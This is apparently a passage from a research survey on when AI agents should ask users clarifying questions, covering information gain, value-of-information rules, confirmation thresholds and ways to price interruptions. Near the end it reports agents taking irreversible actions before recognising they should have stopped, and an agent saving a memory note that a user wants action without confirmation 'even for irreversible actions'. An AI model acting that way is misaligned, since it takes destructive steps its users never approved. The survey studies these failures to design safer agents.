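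CLAIM (Yang et al.) scores an open-domain question by simulating a user's answer, collecting new responses from its models and measuring how far the entropy falls. If the simulation covers only one answer, the score is the gain from that answer, not an average over the answers a user might give.

The user may also be unable to answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" and wrong answers as noise and leave them out of the score. Choudhury and colleagues include this uncertainty by subtracting whatever would remain unpredictable about the answer if the agent already knew what the user wanted:

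EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the interpretation)

They illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions about a man born in the 20th century. The figures are invented.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the person were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

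The question about metal divides the candidates almost evenly, but only because nobody knows the answer for any of them. A rule based only on even splits would rate it nearly as highly as the question about Europe. With GPT-4o, the full formula found 93% of the animals and 86% of the celebrities, compared with 83% and 63% for choosing the most even split, and 45% of each for a simple prompt for the next question.

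The same correction applies to the eight programs. If 40% of users wouldn't know what should happen when the item is missing, that question is worth 0.6 bits instead of 1. If users always answered but were wrong 10% of the time, it would be worth 0.53 bits, slightly less than the lopsided question about a single program would be worth if users always answered it correctly.

An agent that treats every answer as certain can also permanently rule out the right interpretation. Chi and colleagues compared two ways of using the answers to randomly chosen questions when searching for a book. Updating each book's probability after every answer ranked the right book first in 27.4% of searches, while searching with a summary of the whole conversation ranked it first in 42.2%. They found that one inaccurate answer could cause a shift in the probabilities that was hard to reverse.

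### Open and closed questions

Open questions tend to score higher on EIG because they have more possible answers, which can divide the interpretations more finely. But the score can be too high. If 20 candidates give 20 differently worded answers, counting each wording as a distinct answer gives a score of 4.3 bits, even if half of the answers mean the same thing. Choudhury and colleagues allow only multiple-choice questions, partly because the uncertainty in an open answer is hard to measure.

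Open questions did better on APPS, but a program answered them instantly and without error. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a person would find them harder to answer, and recommend questions with a few evenly balanced answers. Their formula has a term for the effort of answering, but its value is the same for every question, so it can't affect which one the agent asks.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each question by the share of candidate programs its least helpful answer would remove, minus a penalty for complicated wording. For the eight programs, that share is 50% for the 4/4 split, 12.5% for 7/1 and 75% for 2/2/2/2. Each question offers at most four options. One question asks what a program should return if a table has several rows for the same user: one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

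Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of open questions, which asked them to supply the correct output for a given input. The average times were similar, at 48 seconds for multiple-choice questions and 56 for open ones.

Errors at these rates can outweigh the advantage of an open question. Suppose a multiple-choice question and an open question each split the eight programs into four groups of two, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the other three groups. With perfect answers, each question would provide 2 bits. At the students' accuracy, the multiple-choice question provides about 1.3 bits and the open one about 0.5. The open question would need to divide the programs more finely to make up the difference, and eight programs allow at most 3 bits.

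The students may have found the multiple-choice questions easier than an agent's user would. Barnaby and colleagues always included the correct program among the candidates, so one of the options was always right. If an agent's options leave out what the user intends, the user has to notice that before choosing one. An open question lets the user state their intention directly.

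## Deciding whether an answer is worth its cost

Even the most informative question may not be worth the interruption. An agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the user's time and effort. That depends on how likely the agent is to be right already and how serious a mistake would be.

### The simplest rule

Suppose an agent has one action in mind, and p is the probability that the user wants it. The action gains G if it is right and loses C if it is wrong. Asking costs k and always settles the matter, so the agent then gets the full gain. The average results are

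acting: pG − (1 − p)C

asking: G − k

Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − p)(G + C) ≤ k. A wrong guess loses C and also forgoes G, so the left side is the average price of guessing. The agent should therefore act only when

p ≥ 1 − k/(G + C)

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for voice assistants by adapting an older rule for classifiers that can decline to answer. The paper sets G to 1 and k to 0.3, which gives a threshold of 0.85 for an action that is easy to reverse (C = 1) and 0.97 for an irreversible one (C = 10). An agent that is 90% sure should therefore carry out the reversible action but ask before the irreversible one, whereas a fixed confidence cut-off would treat both the same way.

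The probability p applies to the whole action, which may depend on several guesses. A voice assistant must correctly guess that the speaker was addressing it, that the speaker is allowed to give the order, and that it heard the words correctly. If each guess is 95% likely to be right and the guesses are independent, p is only 0.86, which barely justifies even the reversible action. The same calculation applies to an agent that guesses three details of a typed request.

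### When the answer may not help

Users sometimes misunderstand a question or give a vague reply. Suppose a question settles the matter with probability q, and otherwise the agent does nothing, at a loss of M. Latif and colleagues show that the threshold then becomes

1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + k)/(G + C)

If one question in five fails and doing nothing carries no penalty, the confidence needed to act without asking falls from 0.85 to 0.75 for the reversible action. For the irreversible action it falls only from 0.97 to 0.95, so even an unreliable question is usually worth asking when a mistake would do serious harm.

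An answer can also be wrong. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, describe a robot that has failed at a task, such as lifting an object. It can carry out the repair for the cause it suspects, or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1. The wrong one costs 11, because the robot has to undo it and start again. A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, which is right with probability p. The average costs are

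acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when p is about 0.59, so the robot should ask below that and act above it. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At p = 0.8, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the person always answered correctly, the expected loss from asking would be 4 and the threshold would be 0.70.

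The threshold also moves with the price of a question:

| Cost of a question | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Never ask |

Pathak and Krishna gave six small open models these costs and let them choose whether to ask or act. From camera images alone, the models correctly identified why an object had slipped about a third of the time or less, so they should have asked at costs of 1 and 3 and acted at 6 and 10. None of them adjusted to the cost in this way. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, regardless of cost, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should measure a model's accuracy in advance and compute the threshold from it, because the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Larger models may respond better to a stated cost.

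The value of a question also depends on how the person words the reply. Cosmos3-Nano chose the right repair in 77% of cases when the person named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options, but in only 48% when the person implied it ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"). Without asking, the model chose correctly 31% of the time for slipped objects and 39% of the time for objects the robot couldn't find. The penalty for a wrong repair is 10 higher than for a right one, and the penalty for asking is 3. A question therefore has to raise accuracy by at least 30 percentage points to be worth asking, and the indirect replies didn't raise it that much.

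### Value of information

The threshold covers one action and one question. Value of information (VoI) extends the same reasoning to any number of actions, questions and answers. Let b(i) be the probability of interpretation i, and U(i, a) the value of taking action a when i is right. An agent that acts now picks the action with the best average value:

V(b) = the largest value of Σ b(i) × U(i, a) over all actions a

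The VoI of a question is the average of this value after the answer, minus its value now:

VoI = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(b)

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the answer's expected benefit and asks only if the result is positive. Rao and Daumé averaged over possible answers in a similar way to rank forum questions, but their method doesn't decide whether to ask one.

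Value of information (VoI) can rank questions very differently from expected information gain (EIG). Suppose an agent is unsure whether the user wants a table as a CSV or JSON file, and whether they want some old files deleted or archived. The figures in this example are invented.

| | File format | Delete or archive |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 50% CSV, 50% JSON | 90% delete, 10% archive |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
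| Cost of a wrong guess | 0.1 | 20 for a wrong deletion, 1 for wrong archiving |
| Average loss without asking | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Delete: 0.1 × 20 = 2; archive: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| VoI | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| VoI minus an asking cost of 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.6 |

The question about the format has the highest expected information gain (EIG), because the answer would remove one bit of uncertainty. But the user can easily convert the file, so the agent should pick a format itself and ask only about deletion.

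If the agent couldn't ask, it should archive the files, even though it is 90% sure the user wants them deleted. Because it has this safer option, the question is worth 0.9 rather than 2. With these numbers, the agent should archive without asking if the probability that the user wants deletion is at most 30%, delete without asking if it is at least 98.5%, and ask if it is in between.

As in Howard's theory, an answer that could not change the action is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can matter by giving the agent authority to act. An agent that is certain the user wants to send a payment may still need the user to say "yes" before sending it.

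### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate each part of the formula. Their agent works in five steps:

1. Write a few candidate questions, five in their guessing games. Each has a fixed set of possible answers, so that the agent can list them.
2. Predict how the user would answer each question under each interpretation, and combine the predictions into a probability for each answer.
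3. For each answer, revise the belief and find the best action.
4. Average the values of those actions, then subtract the value of acting now and the asking cost.
5. Ask the question with the highest result if it is positive, and start again with the user's reply. Otherwise, act.

They tested this on four tasks. The first was to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point. The second was to diagnose one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, for 10 points. The third was to predict which of three flights a user would prefer from five of their earlier choices. The fourth was to buy a product from a shortened request, such as "buy a t-shirt" when the user wanted a particular colour and size.

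The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when it was ready, and to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a cut-off. The table compares VoI with whichever alternative and setting did best in each case. The asking cost has been subtracted from all scores, and the score for the guessing games combines ten animals with one diagnosis.

| Task | Cost per question | GPT-4.1: VoI / best alternative | Gemini 2.5 Flash: VoI / best alternative |
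|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 / 14.40 | 7.38 / 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 / 8.30 | 4.05 / 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.24 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

VoI did best in seven of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and narrowly lost three. This is a strong result because the best alternative varied between comparisons, and a developer would not know in advance which to choose. In the shopping task, though, the benefit of asking questions barely exceeded the cost under any method. At a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored highest when it asked no questions.

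Two dialogues illustrate how the stakes affect when a value-of-information (VoI) agent stops asking questions. Each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. An agent that waited for 90% confidence asked 17. In the diagnosis, the confidence-based agent reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome, while the VoI agent asked 13 and correctly chose constipation.

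VoI did worse when the penalty for each question was high. Dong and colleagues ran the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash at five penalty levels. VoI beat the best alternative at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, but at 0.10 it scored 1.38, while a confidence cut-off scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero. An agent with accurate VoI estimates would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the estimates must have been too high. One possible reason is that the agent asks the question with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals.

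### Corrections as an alternative to questions

In these tests, the interaction ended once the agent acted. In practice, users can often say what is wrong with the result, so the agent can also learn what they want by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* builds this into a system called REVOIR.

If a correction always repairs the mistake, its cost replaces the error cost. Suppose a correction has cost r, including the time the user spends reading the wrong result, and a question has cost k. Acting first then has an average cost of (1 − p)r, and asking first has a cost of k. If r and k are equal, acting first has the lower average cost, because the user would have to answer every question but correct only the wrong guesses.

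This works only if the user notices the mistake. If p = 0.6, r = 0.4 and k = 0.3, acting first costs 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is less than k, so the agent should act. Now suppose the user overlooks one mistake in ten, and an overlooked mistake costs 5. Acting first then costs 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.34, which is more than k, so the agent should ask. A user could overlook the mistake in the list-search function that returns true instead of a position, because their other code may keep running.

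REVOIR chooses between asking and acting at each turn. When it answers questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user meant and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model writes five candidate questions and simulates an answer to each under every hypothesis.
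3. After each simulated answer, REVOIR revises the weights, drafts a reply to the original request and scores the draft against the hypotheses. The weighted average, minus the cost of the question and answer, is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR scores an immediate reply in the same way. If the user can make corrections, it adds the value of a second attempt after a simulated correction, multiplied by the chance that one will be needed. It takes that chance to be 1 minus the largest weight, or 30% if the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.7.
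5. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise replies.

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 factual questions, each with several possible meanings. A simulated user knows which meaning is right, and a language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The comparison includes a version of REVOIR that replaces VoI with EIG but keeps the same hypotheses and costs. It also includes ReAct, a common agent design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

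The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Under the small budget, the agent can write up to 100 words per message and the user up to 50 without penalty. The large budget doubles both limits.

| Method | Questions | Score | Questions + corrections, if allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
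| EIG, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| EIG, large budget | 5.3 | 0.540 | 5.7 + 1.3 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 4.0 | 0.544 | 1.7 + 1.3 | 0.562 |

REVOIR's main advantage with this model is that it interrupts the user less. Its scores are close to those of ReAct and EIG, given how rough the measure is. The scoring model matched people's preference in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers. When users could make corrections, REVOIR with the large budget cut its questions from 4.0 to 1.7 and its total interruptions from 4.0 to 3.1, while the other methods asked more questions than they did without corrections. With the small budget, REVOIR also asked fewer questions, but the corrections raised its total interruptions slightly.

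With two stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when corrections were not possible. The EIG version and the entropy rule came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR's results also held up when the simulated user responded to a fifth of the questions with non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly."

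The second benchmark, ADAPT, tests household planning in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. The agent might have to make an omelette for a user who has not mentioned that they want non-dairy milk or their drinks served first. The score is the share of these hidden preferences that the result satisfies. Every agent used Llama 3.1 70B. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in those examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked about one eleventh as many questions.

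ADAPT provides less evidence about the trade-off between asking and acting, because the penalty for each question was only 0.0005. It mainly shows that REVOIR chose useful questions and stopped when more would add little. REVOIR also asked all its questions before starting the task, so it could not choose them using anything it might have discovered during the task.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

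On CondAmbigQA, models asked fewer clarifying questions when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5.4-mini, running as an ordinary ReAct agent, asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its scores improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. They probably use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the reading they have already chosen, not to consider whether another reading is possible.

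When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately, with some reasoning, it scored higher than all the methods that asked questions, because it often covered several meanings in one reply. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The scoring did not penalise length. Covering several meanings can be a good choice when reading a few extra lines takes less effort than answering a question, but it doesn't work for actions such as booking a flight, where the agent has to choose one option.

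### Who sets the costs

All these calculations need a penalty for asking, measured in the same units as the result, and few users could supply one. Dong and colleagues chose a fixed penalty per question themselves. They acknowledge that real effort is more complicated, since a tenth question may annoy a user more than the first.

REVOIR lets users set a budget for how many words they are willing to read and write in each message. Messages within the budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises linearly to 1 at twice the budget, so a 75-word answer on a 50-word budget has a penalty of 0.5. This budget is easy to understand, but it doesn't count the interruption itself, so ten short questions would carry no penalty.

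*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several agents at once. It assigns separate costs to interrupting the person, the time they spend answering, each search the agent makes and each period in which a task remains unfinished. Delay costs more for urgent tasks. Suppose an interruption costs 0.1, an answer costs 0.2 and each hour of delay costs 0.1. A question costs 0.3 if the person replies immediately, but 0.8 if they are in a meeting for five hours and the agent can do nothing else on the task. Whether a question is worth asking can therefore depend on how soon the person can reply.

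A user can also describe the cost in words. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was available for questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. When told about the supervisor, the agent passed 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks. When told about the executive, it passed 56%, but each question improved its results about 1.4 times as much. The agent responded sensibly to the description, unlike the robot models that ignored a numerical cost. However, the description didn't specify how much success the agent should give up to avoid a question.

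*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses λ for the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of burden on their attention, and it measures the burden of each question instead of just counting questions. An adapted value-of-information (VoI) rule has performed poorly under this kind of measurement.

An agent may also try to learn how much its questions bother a user from how the user reacts. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an example of how this can go wrong. A user asked an agent to delete a file they had added that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to just do it. The agent then saved a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". But the user had only indicated that the question wasn't worth asking about that file. They may well want the agent to confirm a request where a mistake would do more damage,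 such as removing a step that restores access rules on stored data. An agent that learns from such remarks should record what was at stake as well as the complaint, and should estimate how much the user minds being asked separately from how much harm a mistake would do.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Mistakes in irreversible actions are especially harmful, partly because they can't be corrected. They can also limit what the agent can do afterwards. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from a wrong action includes everything that follows from it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a dataset and then rebuilds a report from what is left, the mistake spoils the report as well.

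*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) tests an agent with such a request. The user asks it to clean up a folder of exported account data and "delete the large files that are causing lag", but doesn't say how large a file must be or whether any of the large files matter. An agent that assumes large files are unimportant could delete essential data. But the user is in a hurry to leave, so a question might go unanswered for hours.

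The agent can respond by lowering the error cost, C. If it moves the files to another disk instead of deleting them, the folder still shrinks and the user can get everything back. Under the simplest rule, with G = 1 and k = 0.3, reducing C from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.97 to 0.85, so the agent may be able to act on a belief that would not have justified deletion.

For the most serious actions, the threshold becomes too strict for an agent to verify. If C is 1,000, the agent should act without asking only when p is at least 0.9997. To confirm with 95% confidence that an agent is this reliable, a developer would need about 10,000 comparable cases without an error. Requiring confirmation for every action of that kind is more practical, regardless of the model's estimated probability.

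*AgentAbstain* (2026) takes a similar approach in its test of whether agents know when not to act. If an instruction could lead to different actions, the agent should ask which one the user wants or set out the options. If an action is irreversible and has serious consequences, the agent can ask for confirmation, or finish the safe parts and leave the rest. The test pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. Latif and colleagues report that the best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. They also found that some agents took an irreversible action before recognising that they should have stopped.

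Latif and colleagues also tested giving an agent's decision rule an estimate of the risk. In simulations of a voice assistant, this reduced wrong high-risk actions from 1.4% to at most 0.05%, or 0.3% when the probabilities were unreliable. On recorded speech, such errors were five times as common without the estimate.

### Looking only one question ahead

Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both value a question as if they will act immediately after the answer. This keeps the calculation manageable but can make an agent stop asking too early. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) point out that two observations can be worth making together even when neither is worth making alone.

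Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up some old exports. Deleting them is right only if the user has finished with them and has kept a copy. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. A right deletion gains 1, a wrong one loses 4, and leaving the files alone gains nothing. If the agent asked only one question and the user said "yes", deletion would be right half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so the agent would still leave the files alone. Each question by itself therefore has a VoI of zero. Together they are worth 0.25, because a quarter of users would answer "yes" to both. If each question costs 0.05, the agent should start asking, but it would not do so if it considered only the value of the next question.

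For cases where no single question is worth its cost, Heckerman and colleagues propose a check that takes little computation. The agent ranks the questions by their value minus their cost, then works out the value of the top two together, the top three and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the agent asks the first question in it and repeats the calculation after getting the answer.

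A full search would consider every sequence of questions and answers, and the number of sequences grows very quickly with each step. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from, the agent has about 40 combinations of question and answer to consider for one step, 1,600 for two and 64,000 for three. If a language model has to predict each answer, even looking two steps ahead may be too slow.

A question can also be useful just because its answer shows what to ask next. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, describes a context question whose answer gives no information about the right decision but identifies the group of questions that would settle it. Sengupta therefore scores each question by how much it reveals about the hidden situation, rather than about the final decision. This is a form of EIG, and it would also favour both questions about the exports, since each removes one bit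 of uncertainty. A further calculation then determines whether it is worth continuing. On noisy artificial tasks, this method scored within about 0.003 points of a full three-step search while doing about a twelfth of the work.

The method depends on leaving irrelevant details out of the description of the situation. Sengupta proves that, in one small example, adding one irrelevant detail with four possible values reduces the method's result to zero, because the method uses a question on that detail, while a full search is unaffected. The same weakness led EIG to favour the question about the file format.

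It is less clear how often an agent needs to look further ahead. On nine real datasets, where each "question" revealed one feature of a case, looking three steps ahead instead of two improved the average result by 0.010, and the margin of error included zero. In a guessing game where language models gave the answers, looking a third step ahead raised the share of items identified by about four percentage points. Neither test involved open conversation, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first two steps and that checking small groups of questions would often capture it.

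## Measuring the burden questions put on users

In most experiments so far, researchers simply chose the size of the penalty for asking a question. A better penalty would reflect how a question affects the person who has to answer it. Research on interrupted office work, which predates language-model agents, gives some idea of those effects.

### What interruptions do to people

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. The questions were about personnel matters in one set and unrelated topics in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The times below leave out the interruptions themselves, and the ratings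 are on a 20-point scale.

| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In one experiment, people interrupted with questions worked faster and made no more errors, but they felt more stressed and frustrated. It made little difference whether the questions were related to their work. Measuring only time and errors would have missed this harm. The often-quoted claim that people need 23 minutes to get back to work after an interruption does not come from this experiment.

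The timing of an interruption affects how unpleasant it is. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 25 people divide recordings of computer tasks into steps, and used their answers to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. A good moment fell between steps, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and a bad one in the middle of a step. Sixteen other people then edited text, summarised short videos and searched the web. During most tasks, a full-screen window interrupted them with a news item to pick a headline for.

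Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. The moment had no significant effect on how long the task took or how quickly people returned to it, but with 16 people a difference could easily go unnoticed. Part of the annoyance may have arisen because the bad moment in the video task came while the clip was playing, and the window covered it.

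Other experiments have found more harm to the work itself. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) reports that, in earlier research, interruptions typically increased completion time and error rate and worsened mood.

These results apply only partly to agents. The participants had to respond at once and gained nothing by answering, whereas a user can often leave an agent's question until later, and the answer helps with the user's own task. The experiments suggest that time spent answering is an incomplete measure of burden, and that the same question can be more of a burden at some moments than at others. They don't show whether a useful question bothers people less than a pointless one, because neither experiment varied how useful the questions were.

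### Ways to price a question

The simplest price is a fixed charge per question, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, add a charge for length, but they apply it to the final answer, not to the question:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

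This lets an assistant compare a question with a longer answer that covers several meanings. Suppose a direct guess scores 50 out of 100 on average, α is 10 and β is 0.2. A question that raises accuracy to 75 gains 25 − 10 = 15. An answer with 40 extra words that raises accuracy to 72 gains 22 − 8 = 14, so the assistant should ask. If α were 12, it should give the longer answer.

A fixed penalty for each question discourages good questions as much as bad ones. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) measures burden as the number of actions that involve the user, and reports that penalising these actions in training can harm task performance.

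Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize an agent's questions according to the effort they require from the user. A low-effort question asks for something the user already had in mind and carries no penalty. A medium-effort question, which makes the user think and then reply "I don't know", carries a penalty of 0.1. A high-effort question, which requires the user to read documentation or inspect code, carries a penalty of 0.5. If all the questions are low-effort, the agent gets a bonus of 0.05. For evaluation, the paper also classes a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking, since the user has to find and correct the mistake.

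The burden of a question can also depend on what else the person has to answer. When several agents share one person, a question that an agent could have answered by searching may delay one that only the person can answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no method of scoring each agent's question separately can always rank the right one first. The paper's method instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, this lowered the total burden by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. An agent can also keep searching while its question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, so that the person is interrupted only by the notification.

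### User-attention cost

*Ask Less, Ask Better* combines a fixed charge with two charges that depend on content. Its user-attention cost for a session is the sum, over all the agent's questions, of

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and answer, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be. The middle term penalizes reading effort, and the last term penalizes avoidable questions. Each can add at most 1, so a question's total burden is between 1 and 3 units.

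A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives both scores. Its input includes the conversation up to the question but not the user's reply. A question should get a high v only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task requires it and the user can supply it.

Suppose a shopping agent could ask "Which size do you want?" or "You asked for a blue shirt. Is that right?" Both are easy to read, so let r be 18 for each. If the shopper hasn't mentioned a size, the first question might have a v of 9 and a burden of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. The second asks the shopper to repeat something, so it might have a v of 1 and a burden of 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 units. The table compares this method with the others, using an invented penalty of 0.1 per word for length.

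| Method | "Which size do you want?" | "You asked for a blue shirt. Is that right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the question | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Limit on the number of questions | Uses one | Uses one |
| Sun and colleagues' penalty | 0 | 0 |
| User-attention cost | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Sun and colleagues' method doesn't penalise the second question, because the shopper can answer it without effort. The length penalty ranks the two questions correctly, but only because the pointless one happens to be longer.

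### Whether people agree with the cost

To test the burden scores, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations without seeing the scores and chose the more tiring one in each pair. In 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions. They chose that conversation as more tiring in only 62.5% of their answers, leaving out ties, but judged its questions to be the greater burden in 90.8% of answers.

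In each of the other 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, so counting questions could not rank them. The table shows how often the annotators found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring; guessing would give 50%.

| Score used to rank the conversations | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Full user-attention cost | 75.0% |
| Avoidability alone | 73.6% |
| Reading effort alone | 57.3% |
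| Number of words in the questions | 56.7% |

Pointless questions therefore seem to tire people more than long ones. This supports the penalty for avoidable questions but provides little evidence about the penalty for reading effort, because the paired conversations barely differed in how hard their questions were to read. The typical gap was 0.1 units, compared with 0.7 for avoidability. The choice of pairs also favored the full burden measure, since every pair with equal numbers of questions had a gap of at least 0.5 units.

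The annotators judged transcripts of other people's conversations, which may feel different from answering the questions during a working day. The scores also depend on the model that gives them. On 80 other pairs of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with annotators 90% of the time about which question was more worth asking, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.6 agreed with the annotators only 77% of the time, although the researchers had developed those instructions using GPT-5.6 Sol.

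### Limits on the number of questions

An interruption budget is a hard limit on how many questions an agent may ask in a task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tests limits of one, two and three questions with eight models on 382 tasks in four customer-service domains: retail, airline, telecom and online shopping. The simulated user begins with a vague request, such as "Find me milks & creams", and reveals dietary needs, package size or a maximum price only when asked. The agent is told its limit. After it has used all its questions, the system refuses any more and tells it to continue with the information it has.

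The table gives averages over all models and domains. Reward is the benchmark's score for the finished task, out of 100. The last column shows how much of the improvement over an agent that never asks remains under each limit.

| Limit | Cost saved | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
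| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The share of total reward measures how much worse the user's results become, and by that measure a limit of one question appears to do little harm. But even an agent that asks nothing keeps 72% of the reward, because it can complete many tasks without asking. The share of the gain from asking shows whether the limit removes only wasteful questions. The limit clearly removes useful ones too, because an agent allowed one question loses half of that gain.

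Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the user minds being asked. Without a limit, agents gained an average of 3.2 points of reward per unit of burden, but the extra burden from exceeding a three-question limit brought only 1.8 points per unit. The limit is therefore better only for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of burden.

The averages combine very different results from different domains. In online shopping, one message preserved 93% of the gain, because an agent can ask about size, colour and price together. In the other three domains, one message preserved 20% to 35%. Because the limit counts messages, which contained about two questions each, an agent benefits from putting several questions into one message. Counting the separate questions instead reduces the savings only slightly, to 68%, 47% and 32%.

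More importantly, the limit doesn't cover messages that company policy requires, such as identity checks. Agents sent between three and four of these per task. If each one also counts as a unit, the savings shrink to 38%, 27% and 17%.

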